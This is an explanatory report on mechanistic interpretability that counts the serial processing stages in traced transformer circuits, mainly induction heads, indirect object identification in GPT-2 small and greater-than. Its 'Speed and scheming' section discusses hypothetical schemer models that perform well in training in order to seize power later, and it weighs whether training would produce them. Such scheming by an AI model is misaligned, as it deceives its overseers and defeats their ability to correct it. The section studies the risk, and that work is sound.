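# How many serial processing stages reverse-engineered language model circuits have

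## What counts as a serial stage, and why the number matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that works out, component by component, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Its main findings in language models are circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence or repeating a phrase from earlier in the text. Researchers usually describe a circuit by its parts and what each part does. A circuit also has a length, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another within the single run of the model that produces one word. Some components can run in parallel because they don't need each other's outputs, while others can run only after the components that supply their inputs.

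The number of serial stages is easy to misjudge. A circuit diagram may span all of a model's layers even though the computation has only two steps, and a two-line description in English may not make clear that a computation takes four. Counting the stages correctly requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors at all token positions, and the model predicts the next token. This run from input tokens to prediction is called a forward pass.

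*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms that much later circuit work uses. The description centres on the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. Because layers only add, layer 11 can still read what layer 2 wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. A component can therefore take its input directly from any earlier component, skipping the layers between them.

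Each layer of the stack has two halves. One is a set of attention heads that run in parallel, and the other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and its work splits cleanly into two parts. The query-key part settles where the head reads. At its own position the head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each position, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value part settles what the head carries: it computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors by the weights, and adds the result to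 the residual stream at the head's own position. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head writes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which produce the queries and keys, appear only inside $A$.

An MLP layer can transform the residual stream at each position in ways that a weighted average cannot, but it cannot read from other positions. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, yet Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made far less progress in understanding them than in understanding heads. Much of the work on circuits has the same gap. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable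 next token.

Attention heads in different layers may not depend on each other. If they all read only the original tokens, they are in effect one very wide layer. Serial depth requires composition, where a later head takes an earlier head's output as its query, key or value input. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, so its attention can depend on something the earlier head computed. Value composition changes what the later head carries. The two attention patterns then multiply, and the pair acts like one head with a longer reach, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. This still takes two operations in sequence, because the later head can only copy what the earlier one has already written.

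### The induction head, a circuit of two stages

The induction head is the simplest well-understood case of composition. In a text of the form [A][B] … [A], where token A was followed by token B earlier and now appears again, the circuit predicts B. For example, if the tokenizer splits the surname "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", a model can use this circuit to predict "ley" after "Durs" when the full name has appeared once before in the passage.

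At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back and writes A's identity into the residual stream, which now encodes both the current token, B, and the one before it, A. The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second A, and its query carries that token's identity. Its keys come from the stored identities of preceding tokens, so the key at B matches and the head attends there. Its output-value part then copies B's identity to the current position and raises the logit of B. This is key composition, and it takes two attention stages. A verbal description might list three steps (record the predecessor, find the match, copy the token), but the last two happen inside one head.

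A variant works in models whose residual stream contains position information. One head attends to the earlier A and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after it. This variant uses query composition instead of key composition, and also takes two attention stages.

Two experiments support this account. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small two-layer model trained to 99.99% accuracy on a similar task. Cutting the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, with the second layer's attention patterns and values held fixed, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. So by the end of training, nearly everything the first-layer heads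 contributed went through the second layer, as we would expect from a serial dependence. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also contributed directly to the output.

One-layer models without MLPs can only sometimes imitate induction. Elhage and colleagues found that these models learn cruder rules called skip-trigrams: if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely. For example, when "Ralph" has appeared as a single token and the current token is the fragment "R", a head can attend back to "Ralph" and predict "alph". But these rules come from fixed statistics about which tokens go together, and they have side effects. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. In a single layer, the key at an earlier position can't reflect the token before it, because no earlier layer has copied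 that information there.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. A one-layer transformer that solves the task on every input must satisfy

$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

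which means that its size has to grow at least in proportion to the input. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds the position of one bit in it. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position. A counting argument shows that her message needs at least $k$ bits. The game can be written as a token sequence containing Alice's bits, with a marker token just before the bit Bob wants and the same marker at the very end. A model that solves the induction task on this sequence outputs Bob's bit. In a single attention layer, the output at the last position is a weighted average, which separates into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can send her part in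 a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $k$.

The result concerns how a one-layer model must grow as its input gets longer, and it rules out little at the sizes of real models. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 32 bits per number, the product for one layer of GPT-2 small is about 295,000, far above the model's limit of 1,024 tokens. The evidence that trained one-layer models fail is empirical. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which two-layer models learned the task and one-layer models proved hard to train on it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists recognizing correctly nested brackets as another task that no small single-layer transformer can do.

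A harder version of the task doesn't automatically need a longer circuit. For example, an induction head may have to match the last $k$ tokens instead of just the last one, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers suffice for any $k$.

### The counting rule

A circuit can be drawn as a graph in which each node is one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first node's output feeds the second and an experiment shows that the connection matters. The usual experiment is path patching, which replaces the signal along one path with the signal from another input. The number of serial stages is the number of heads and MLP layers on the longest chain of arrows from the input tokens to the logits.

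One number is not enough to describe a circuit, and the numbers people quote can differ widely. Consider an invented circuit in a 12-layer model that finds a date in a text and repeats it. Three heads, two in layer 1 and one in layer 2, mark a token as a date. The MLP in layer 3 recodes the marks. Two heads, in layers 6 and 7, carry the recoded mark to the last position. Four heads, one in layer 9, two in layer 10 and one in layer 11, use the mark to attend to the date and copy the date to the output. No head feeds another head in its own group.

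| Number | What it measures | Invented circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional steps | Steps of the algorithm in words that researchers ascribe to the circuit | 2 (find the date, repeat it) |
| Attention stages | Attention heads on the longest path | 3 |
| All stages | Heads and MLP layers on the longest path | 4 |
| Width | Components that work in parallel at the same stage | 3, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Layer span | Distance from the first to the last layer in use, out of the layers available | Layers 1 to 11 of 12 |
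| Share of behaviour explained | Performance that remains with everything outside the circuit switched off | 85% |

This circuit has ten components, but a signal passes through only four of them on its way to the answer. The four copying heads are in three different layers but form a single stage, because they all depend on the same input and none depends on another's output. The circuit looks deep by layer span, since it reaches from almost the bottom of the model to almost the top, but its description in words has two steps.

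The stage count also depends on which connections researchers have tested and kept. If a later experiment showed that the carrying head in layer 6 also feeds the one in layer 7, the longest path would have five stages, four of them attention stages, even though the circuit would still have the same ten components in the same layers. Researchers use their judgement to decide how strong an effect must be for a connection to count.

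The last row of the table gives the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that survives when the rest of the model is switched off. To switch components off, Wang and colleagues tried setting their outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they receive. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same form with unrelated names, which removes the information about the particular names and keeps the rest. If a circuit keeps 85% of the performance, untraced paths carry the remainder, and those paths may be longer than the traced ones.

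Attention stages and total stages need separate rows because many researchers trace only attention heads. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not intervene on MLP layers. Tracing a circuit this way measures the number of attention stages but gives only a lower bound on the total, because any connection in the circuit could pass through an untraced MLP layer.

The definition of a serial stage is partly a convention. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that one can argue over whether normalisation is a layer of its own, or whether attention should count as deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. In this report, an attention head or an MLP layer counts as one stage, and normalisation and the conversions between tokens and vectors count as zero. These stages are coarse units, since even a single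 head sums over every earlier token, which takes many elementary additions, some of them in sequence.

### Why a long prompt adds no depth

Earlier token positions do not lengthen the chain of serial stages, even though a language model has usually processed hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. This holds even when a circuit uses work done at an earlier position, as the induction circuit does with its previous-token head.

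The forward pass can be drawn as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. An MLP layer reads the residual stream at its own position and writes its result further up the same column. An attention head reads its own column and those to its left, at the height of its layer, and writes its result further up its own column. Every operation therefore moves information up, and attention can also move it right. What layer 5 computes at the third token is available at the fourth and later tokens only to layer 6 and above, even if the computer processed the third token much earlier and kept the results in memory.

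The number of layers limits the length of every path. In a 12-layer model, no path can contain more than 12 attention stages, or 24 stages counting the MLP layers, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds computation in parallel, and in GPT-2 small each extra token adds 144 attention-head computations that run alongside the rest. A model that follows a series of clues, each pointing to the next, one link at a time uses one attention layer per link, however far apart the clues are in the text.

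A transformer can get past the cap by producing a token. The sampled token enters at the bottom of the grid as new input, and a new forward pass can build on it using all the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that in an ordinary transformer, information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through written-out reasoning. A recurrent network has no such cap, because it passes its internal state from token to token within the same layer, so its longest path grows with the length of the text.

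The cap depends on the model's design, which can change. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) confirm in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the longest computation a standard transformer can do without passing through readable text is roughly proportional to its layer count, and they find that this length has grown only slowly in models with public weights. They also name the exceptions. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector back to the bottom of the stack instead of a word, so a path can continue through as many passes as the model makes.

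### Speed and scheming

The number of serial stages bears on whether training is likely to produce a schemer, as some researchers fear. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. It would have more to work out than a model that just aims at the task. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, described a model that cares about gold coins. Before it can do well in training, it has to reason that serving the training goal now will get it more gold coins later. A model that already has the intended goal can start on the task at once. If training favours short computations, the extra steps make training less likely to produce a schemer.

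Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a rough estimate of how much of a model's computation scheming would use. It imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and supposes that deciding to play along with training takes at least ten of those steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. A schemer might also need fewer parameters because its goal is simpler, and Carlsmith puts that reduction at 0.0001%. He guesses that the extra computation matters more than the reduction in parameters, although both effects could be too small to influence training. The share of computation depends heavily on how many stages the model has and how many the extra reasoning takes. GPT-3 has 96 layers and so at most 192 stages, and if each of the ten steps filled one of them, the share would be about 5%. It would be lower if the model did this reasoning in parallel with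 its work on the task, or stored the conclusion instead of deriving it each time, and Carlsmith allows for both.

The main reply comes from Hubinger himself, who thinks a preference for speed is uncompetitive because developers build bigger models to get the better performance that more computation allows. He also points to double descent, in which performance on new data can get worse as models grow to around the size at which they just manage to fit the training data, and then improve again as they grow further. Picking the smallest model that fits would therefore mean picking close to the worst. However, the curve he used varies the width of the model's internal representation, so it is evidence about how limiting total computation affects performance and doesn't show the effect of limiting serial stages alone.

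## Hand-traced circuits for indirect object identification

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out these steps, and later researchers have used the circuit to test their methods.

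The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model's score on each sentence was its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

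Five positions in the example matter for the circuit: "Mary", the first "John", the word after it ("went"), the second "John", and the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

### Tracing the circuit backward

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, using path patching at each step to identify which heads feed the part of the circuit they had already found. The second input for the patching was the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Henry gave a drink to". No name repeats in that sentence, so nothing marks any name as the answer.

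To test, for example, whether head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, both counted from zero) feeds the query of head 9.9, the researchers run the model on both sentences and store every head's output. They rerun the original sentence with every head held at its stored output from that sentence, except 7.9, which is given its output from the sentence with unrelated names. They record the query that 9.9 computes in this run. Then they run the original sentence once more, give 9.9 the recorded query and let everything after it run normally. If the logit difference falls, the route from 7.9 to the query of 9.9 matters.

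The method holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route through a third head. It therefore finds single links between heads, which are what we need to count attention stages. But it recomputes the MLP layers, so a link from head 7.9 to head 9.9 may run through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8.

### The long branch and the short branch

When the model runs, information flows in the opposite direction to the tracing. The longest traced path starts with two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. At "went", they attend to the previous token and write John's identity into the residual stream. On sequences of random tokens, these two heads attend to the previous token more strongly than any other head does.

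The induction heads act at the second "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the clearest examples, and 5.8 and 5.9 do the same less cleanly. They attend to "went", as in any induction circuit, but here later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode this pointer.

Four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, act at the last word. (S stands for the subject, John.) On average they put about half of their attention on the second "John", and they move information from there to the last word. Their output enters the queries of the next group of heads and makes those heads attend less to John. Patching this route for all four heads at once shifted attention from "Mary" back towards the first "John".

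The last group is the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They also act at the last word, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's output-value matrices to it and computed the resulting logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

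A shorter branch begins with the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, and the less consistent 0.10. At the second "John", these heads attend directly to the first "John" and write its position, which the S-inhibition heads read just as they read the output of the induction heads. This branch doesn't need previous-token heads because the duplicate-token heads detect the repetition by themselves.

### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

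The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals. A position signal encodes where the first "John" appears, and a token signal encodes the name John itself. Either can steer the name movers away from John.

To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the places of "Mary" and the first "John", for instance, inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when only the token signal was inverted and to −0.99 when only the position signal was, so that the model now preferred "John". With both inverted it was −3.16. A simple sum fits these results:

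$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the names are random. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of John rather than their place in the text, because patching in signals from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference almost unchanged.

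The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads at the second "John". Altering this signal in their output lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names in their output while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the token signal must reach the S-inhibition heads mostly by another route. The simplest possibility is that they copy it from the second "John", which they already attend to. That route would have only two attention stages, an S-inhibition head followed by a name mover.

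### Three steps, but up to four attention stages

The circuit's algorithm has three functional steps. The short branch performs them in three attention stages: a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The long branch has four stages because it finds the repetition by induction, which takes two heads in sequence. The long branch also uses all three kinds of composition, since the previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the induction heads supply the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

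The circuit depends on both branches, so the long branch's fourth stage matters. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing groups of heads from the circuit, with the rest of the model already switched off. The logit difference was 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the four induction heads, and 1.31 without the two previous-token heads, all far below the full model's 3.56.

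The four S-inhibition heads lie in layers 7 and 8, but they seem to form a single stage. A layer 7 head that writes at the last word would affect a layer 8 head mainly through the layer 8 head's query, and path patching showed no significant effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | stores John's identity |
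| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | writes the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | writes the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | steers name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
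| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | mostly copies names, mainly when the name movers are off |

The circuit is much wider than it is long. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes, and 17 of the heads act at the last word. Many of the heads add little to the score. Wang and colleagues tried a reduced circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the less consistent members of other classes. It came about as close to the full model's performance as the 26-head circuit did. Both circuits have four attention stages, so the extra heads don't make the circuit longer, at least judging by the traced links.

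### Backup heads and a possible fifth stage

The two negative name movers attend to the right name, as name movers do, but lower its logit. Removing both raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high training loss.

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight heads that previously had little influence compensated for much of the loss. Four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two each attend to one mention of John. The negative heads' effects also became less negative, and head 10.7's effect turned positive.

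Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is not a response to damage at all. Instead of deleting an upstream component, they varied its signal by degrees. They call the degree $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. They found that the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ follows a straight line,

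$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later component opposes the upstream signal even in the undamaged model. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair when only "on" and "off" are compared. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted most of the variation at strengths in between. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

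This affects the stage count because it implies that some later heads always depend on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues note that the outputs of later backup and negative heads depend on earlier heads of the same kinds. A path such as 2.2, 5.5, 7.9, 9.9, 10.7 would then have five attention stages. The last head adjusts how strongly the model favours "Mary", but the first four are enough to produce the name. Four is therefore the better count for how the model finds the answer, and five is reasonable if the count includes the final adjustment.

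### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the 26 heads and the MLP layers was replaced by averages. That score alone can't show that the circuit is complete, because if a model had two separate circuits for the same task and either one was enough, a researcher who found only one would still measure high faithfulness.

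To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit were complete, the results should stay close whichever heads were removed. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. The researchers then ran a greedy search, adding the head that most widened the gap at each step, and found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets mix heads from several classes, and one consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. Components outside the circuit evidently matter when these heads are removed, and nobody knows how many stages those components form.

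A behavioural test supports the first step of the recipe, finding the repeated name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that the right name was repeated too. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

The 87% also depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes of method. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from a single other sentence instead of an average over many, and when they replaced outputs at every token position instead of only at positions outside the circuit. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

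Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of links between heads but tested it as a set of heads. Their test leaves every connection among the 26 heads in place, including those not in the diagram, so it gives little evidence about the order in which the heads must act. One of the changes Miller and colleagues made was to cut every link outside the diagram. The median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The traced links are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they don't reproduce the full computation, because the links left out must on balance work against the right name.

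Scores also vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts when the object in the sentence was "the keys", against 7.5% for seven other objects. Their overall accuracy of 79.7% isn't comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report, because they counted a prompt as a success only if the right name was the first word the model wrote, while Wang and colleagues measured only which of two names had the higher logit. A model can fail the stricter test by writing some other word, even if the circuit ranks the two names correctly.

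### The missing MLP layers

Wang and colleagues traced only attention heads, since the task consists largely of moving names and pointers between positions, but they briefly checked the MLP layers too. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out any single later layer had little effect, but knocking out all eleven later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

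The later MLPs matter as a group, although no single one is essential. They might compensate for one another, or each might make a small contribution. Some of the damage could also come from disrupting the model in general, since losing eleven of its twelve MLP layers puts it far from its normal state. The experiment can't show whether the MLPs contribute to the answer in series or in parallel.

This leaves the total number of stages very uncertain. The long branch has at least four, one for each head. The first MLP layer runs before these heads and probably prepares the token vectors they read, which would make five. A path through heads 2.2, 5.5, 7.9 and 9.9 could also include all twelve MLP layers before, between and after the heads, for a total of 16 stages.

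### What backward tracing can miss

At each round of backward tracing, the researcher keeps the heads with a large effect and drops the others. This can miss heads like the backup heads, which have little direct effect until the name movers are turned off. It could also miss a function spread over many heads, because disrupting any single link would not lower the logit difference much.

Wang and colleagues traced what feeds the name movers' queries but not what feeds their keys or values. They left these out because they thought that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task, and that the values mostly copy the name. These assumptions are sensible, but an important link into the keys or values could make the path longer. The researchers also say they don't understand what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In an appendix,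 they found that heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, so part of this attention depends on heads already in the circuit.

The choice of comparison sentence also limits what patching can reveal. The original and patched-in sentences have the same grammar and differ only in their names. The model works out that a name should come next in the same way for both, so patching can't detect that part of the computation. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who want to include it should set outputs to zero, while those who take the need for a name as given should use averages. If zeroing outputs added components upstream of the name movers, the same sentence could have a longer circuit under a broader definition of the task.

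### Automated searches

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that runs these experiments automatically. It starts at the output and works back through the model's graph of connections, ablating each one in turn and keeping those whose removal changes the output enough. The paper reports that ACDC and a rival method, which learns which components can be switched off, both recovered most of the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand.

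Such comparisons treat the hand-traced circuit as the correct answer, which Miller and colleagues think can mislead. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights come from a program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about positions, which is the same for every text of a given length. Testing the connection by setting it to zero shows that the model needs it, but testing it by substituting the signal from another text shows no effect. ACDC's developers had used the first test to define the correct circuit and the second to search for it, so their algorithm appeared to miss a connection. When Miller and colleagues used the same test for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

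The longest path in that small circuit runs through an MLP layer and then the head with or without the disputed connection, so the circuit's length doesn't change. In a larger circuit, a similar disagreement could add or remove a stage. Like hand tracing, ACDC works backward from the output and needs a threshold, so a match between the two is weaker support than a match from an unrelated method would be.

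In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones. But when asked directly about the IOI circuit, the model could recite head numbers and their functions from memory. The agent's agreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore poor evidence that an independent investigator would reach the same account.

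A different experiment by Haklay and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored how well a grouping keeps similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, and random groupings scored about −0.28. This supports the division into classes but doesn't test the order in which the classes run.

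### The circuit in other models

There is much less evidence that other models use the same stages. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads directly affects the logits there too. However, some of those heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than name movers.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for naming an object's colour after a description of several coloured objects. The colour circuit shares most of its components with the IOI circuit. This suggests that the shared heads are general tools for picking one item out of several, and makes the IOI circuit less likely to be an accident of one small model. Shared heads can still run in a different order or form paths of a different length.

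*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) describes the closest match outside the GPT-2 family, an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, a small research model. Haklay and colleagues count 14 heads in this circuit, in seven groups. One head is labeled a previous-token head, as in GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues doubt that label because, on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention to the previous token only 42% of the time. The head may behave differently on IOI sentences, so this doesn't refute the label. But the long branch gets its fourth stage from the previous-token heads, so doubt about this one makes the four-stage count less secure for Pythia.

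A comparison of six models raises the possibility that larger ones use additional routes. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 small, medium and large, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the experiment isolates two small sets of directions in the internal vectors that carry the answer, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the last word. It then removes one or both sets and measures how well the model still separates right names from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

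In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the repeated name lowered the score to 0.52. This fits the circuit of Wang and colleagues, in which everything that marks John as the wrong answer passes through the second "John". In the other five models, the same removal left scores of 0.76 to 0.88, and only removal at both positions lowered them to 0.55 or below. Some information in those models may therefore reach the last word without passing through the repeated name.

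The result depends on how many directions the experiment removes. With larger sets of directions, removing them at the repeated name alone was also enough in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 large and LLaMA-3.1, neither position was enough by itself. Extra routes could be shorter or longer than the known ones, and removing a signal at two positions doesn't show how many heads lie between them.

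Even models with the same architecture can differ in the width of the circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last word decide the answer. They replaced these outputs with ones from a sentence in which the other name repeats, and checked whether the model switched its answer in more than 90% of cases. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five models needed two.

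Two or three heads is far fewer than the 17 that act at the last word in the hand-traced circuit. The two numbers measure different things, because a few heads can be enough to switch the answer even when many others contribute to it. He and colleagues also followed one model through the second half of its training. At a stricter threshold of 95%, the smallest set of heads that was enough to switch the answer grew from two to three and then shrank back to two, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

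### The tally

For GPT-2 small, the count from the hand-traced circuit is as follows.

| Number | Count for indirect object identification |
|---|---|
| Functional steps | 3 (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other) |
| Attention stages | 4 on the long branch and 3 on the short one; 5 if the path continues through a negative name mover |
| All stages | At least 4, probably at least 5 with the first MLP layer, and at most 16 on a path with four heads |
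| Width | 2 previous-token, 4 induction, 4 S-inhibition and 3 name-mover heads on the long branch; 3 duplicate-token heads on the short one; 2 negative and 8 backup heads near the output |
| Layer span | All 12 layers for the whole circuit |
| Share of behaviour explained | 87% by the original measure, and over 100% when only the traced links remain |

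## Hand-traced circuits for greater-than and docstring completion

Untraced MLP layers make the number of stages in the IOI circuit uncertain, but two other hand-traced circuits avoid this problem. The greater-than circuit, which compares years, does most of its computation in MLP layers that the researchers traced. The docstring circuit completes Python documentation in a model with no MLP layers, so every stage is an attention stage.

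### Greater-than: one move, then arithmetic

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible model continues with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They generated 10,000 sentences from the same template, with 120 nouns such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage" and with start years ending in 02 to 98. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, their main score is the probability difference

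$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y .$$

The first score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. A model could do well on this score by always answering 99, so the paper adds a second one, the probability of the year just after the start year YY minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 small scored 6.0% on it, so its probabilities do jump at the start year.

The replacement signals for path patching came from the same sentence with its start year changed to end in 01. A component that receives this signal behaves as if nearly every year were a valid answer, and the probability difference falls.

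Patching backward from the logits showed that the components with the largest direct effects were the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1, all acting at the last token, "17". The MLPs rely on attention heads for the start year, and the next rounds of patching identified those heads. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 feed MLP 8, and head 9.1 feeds MLP 9.

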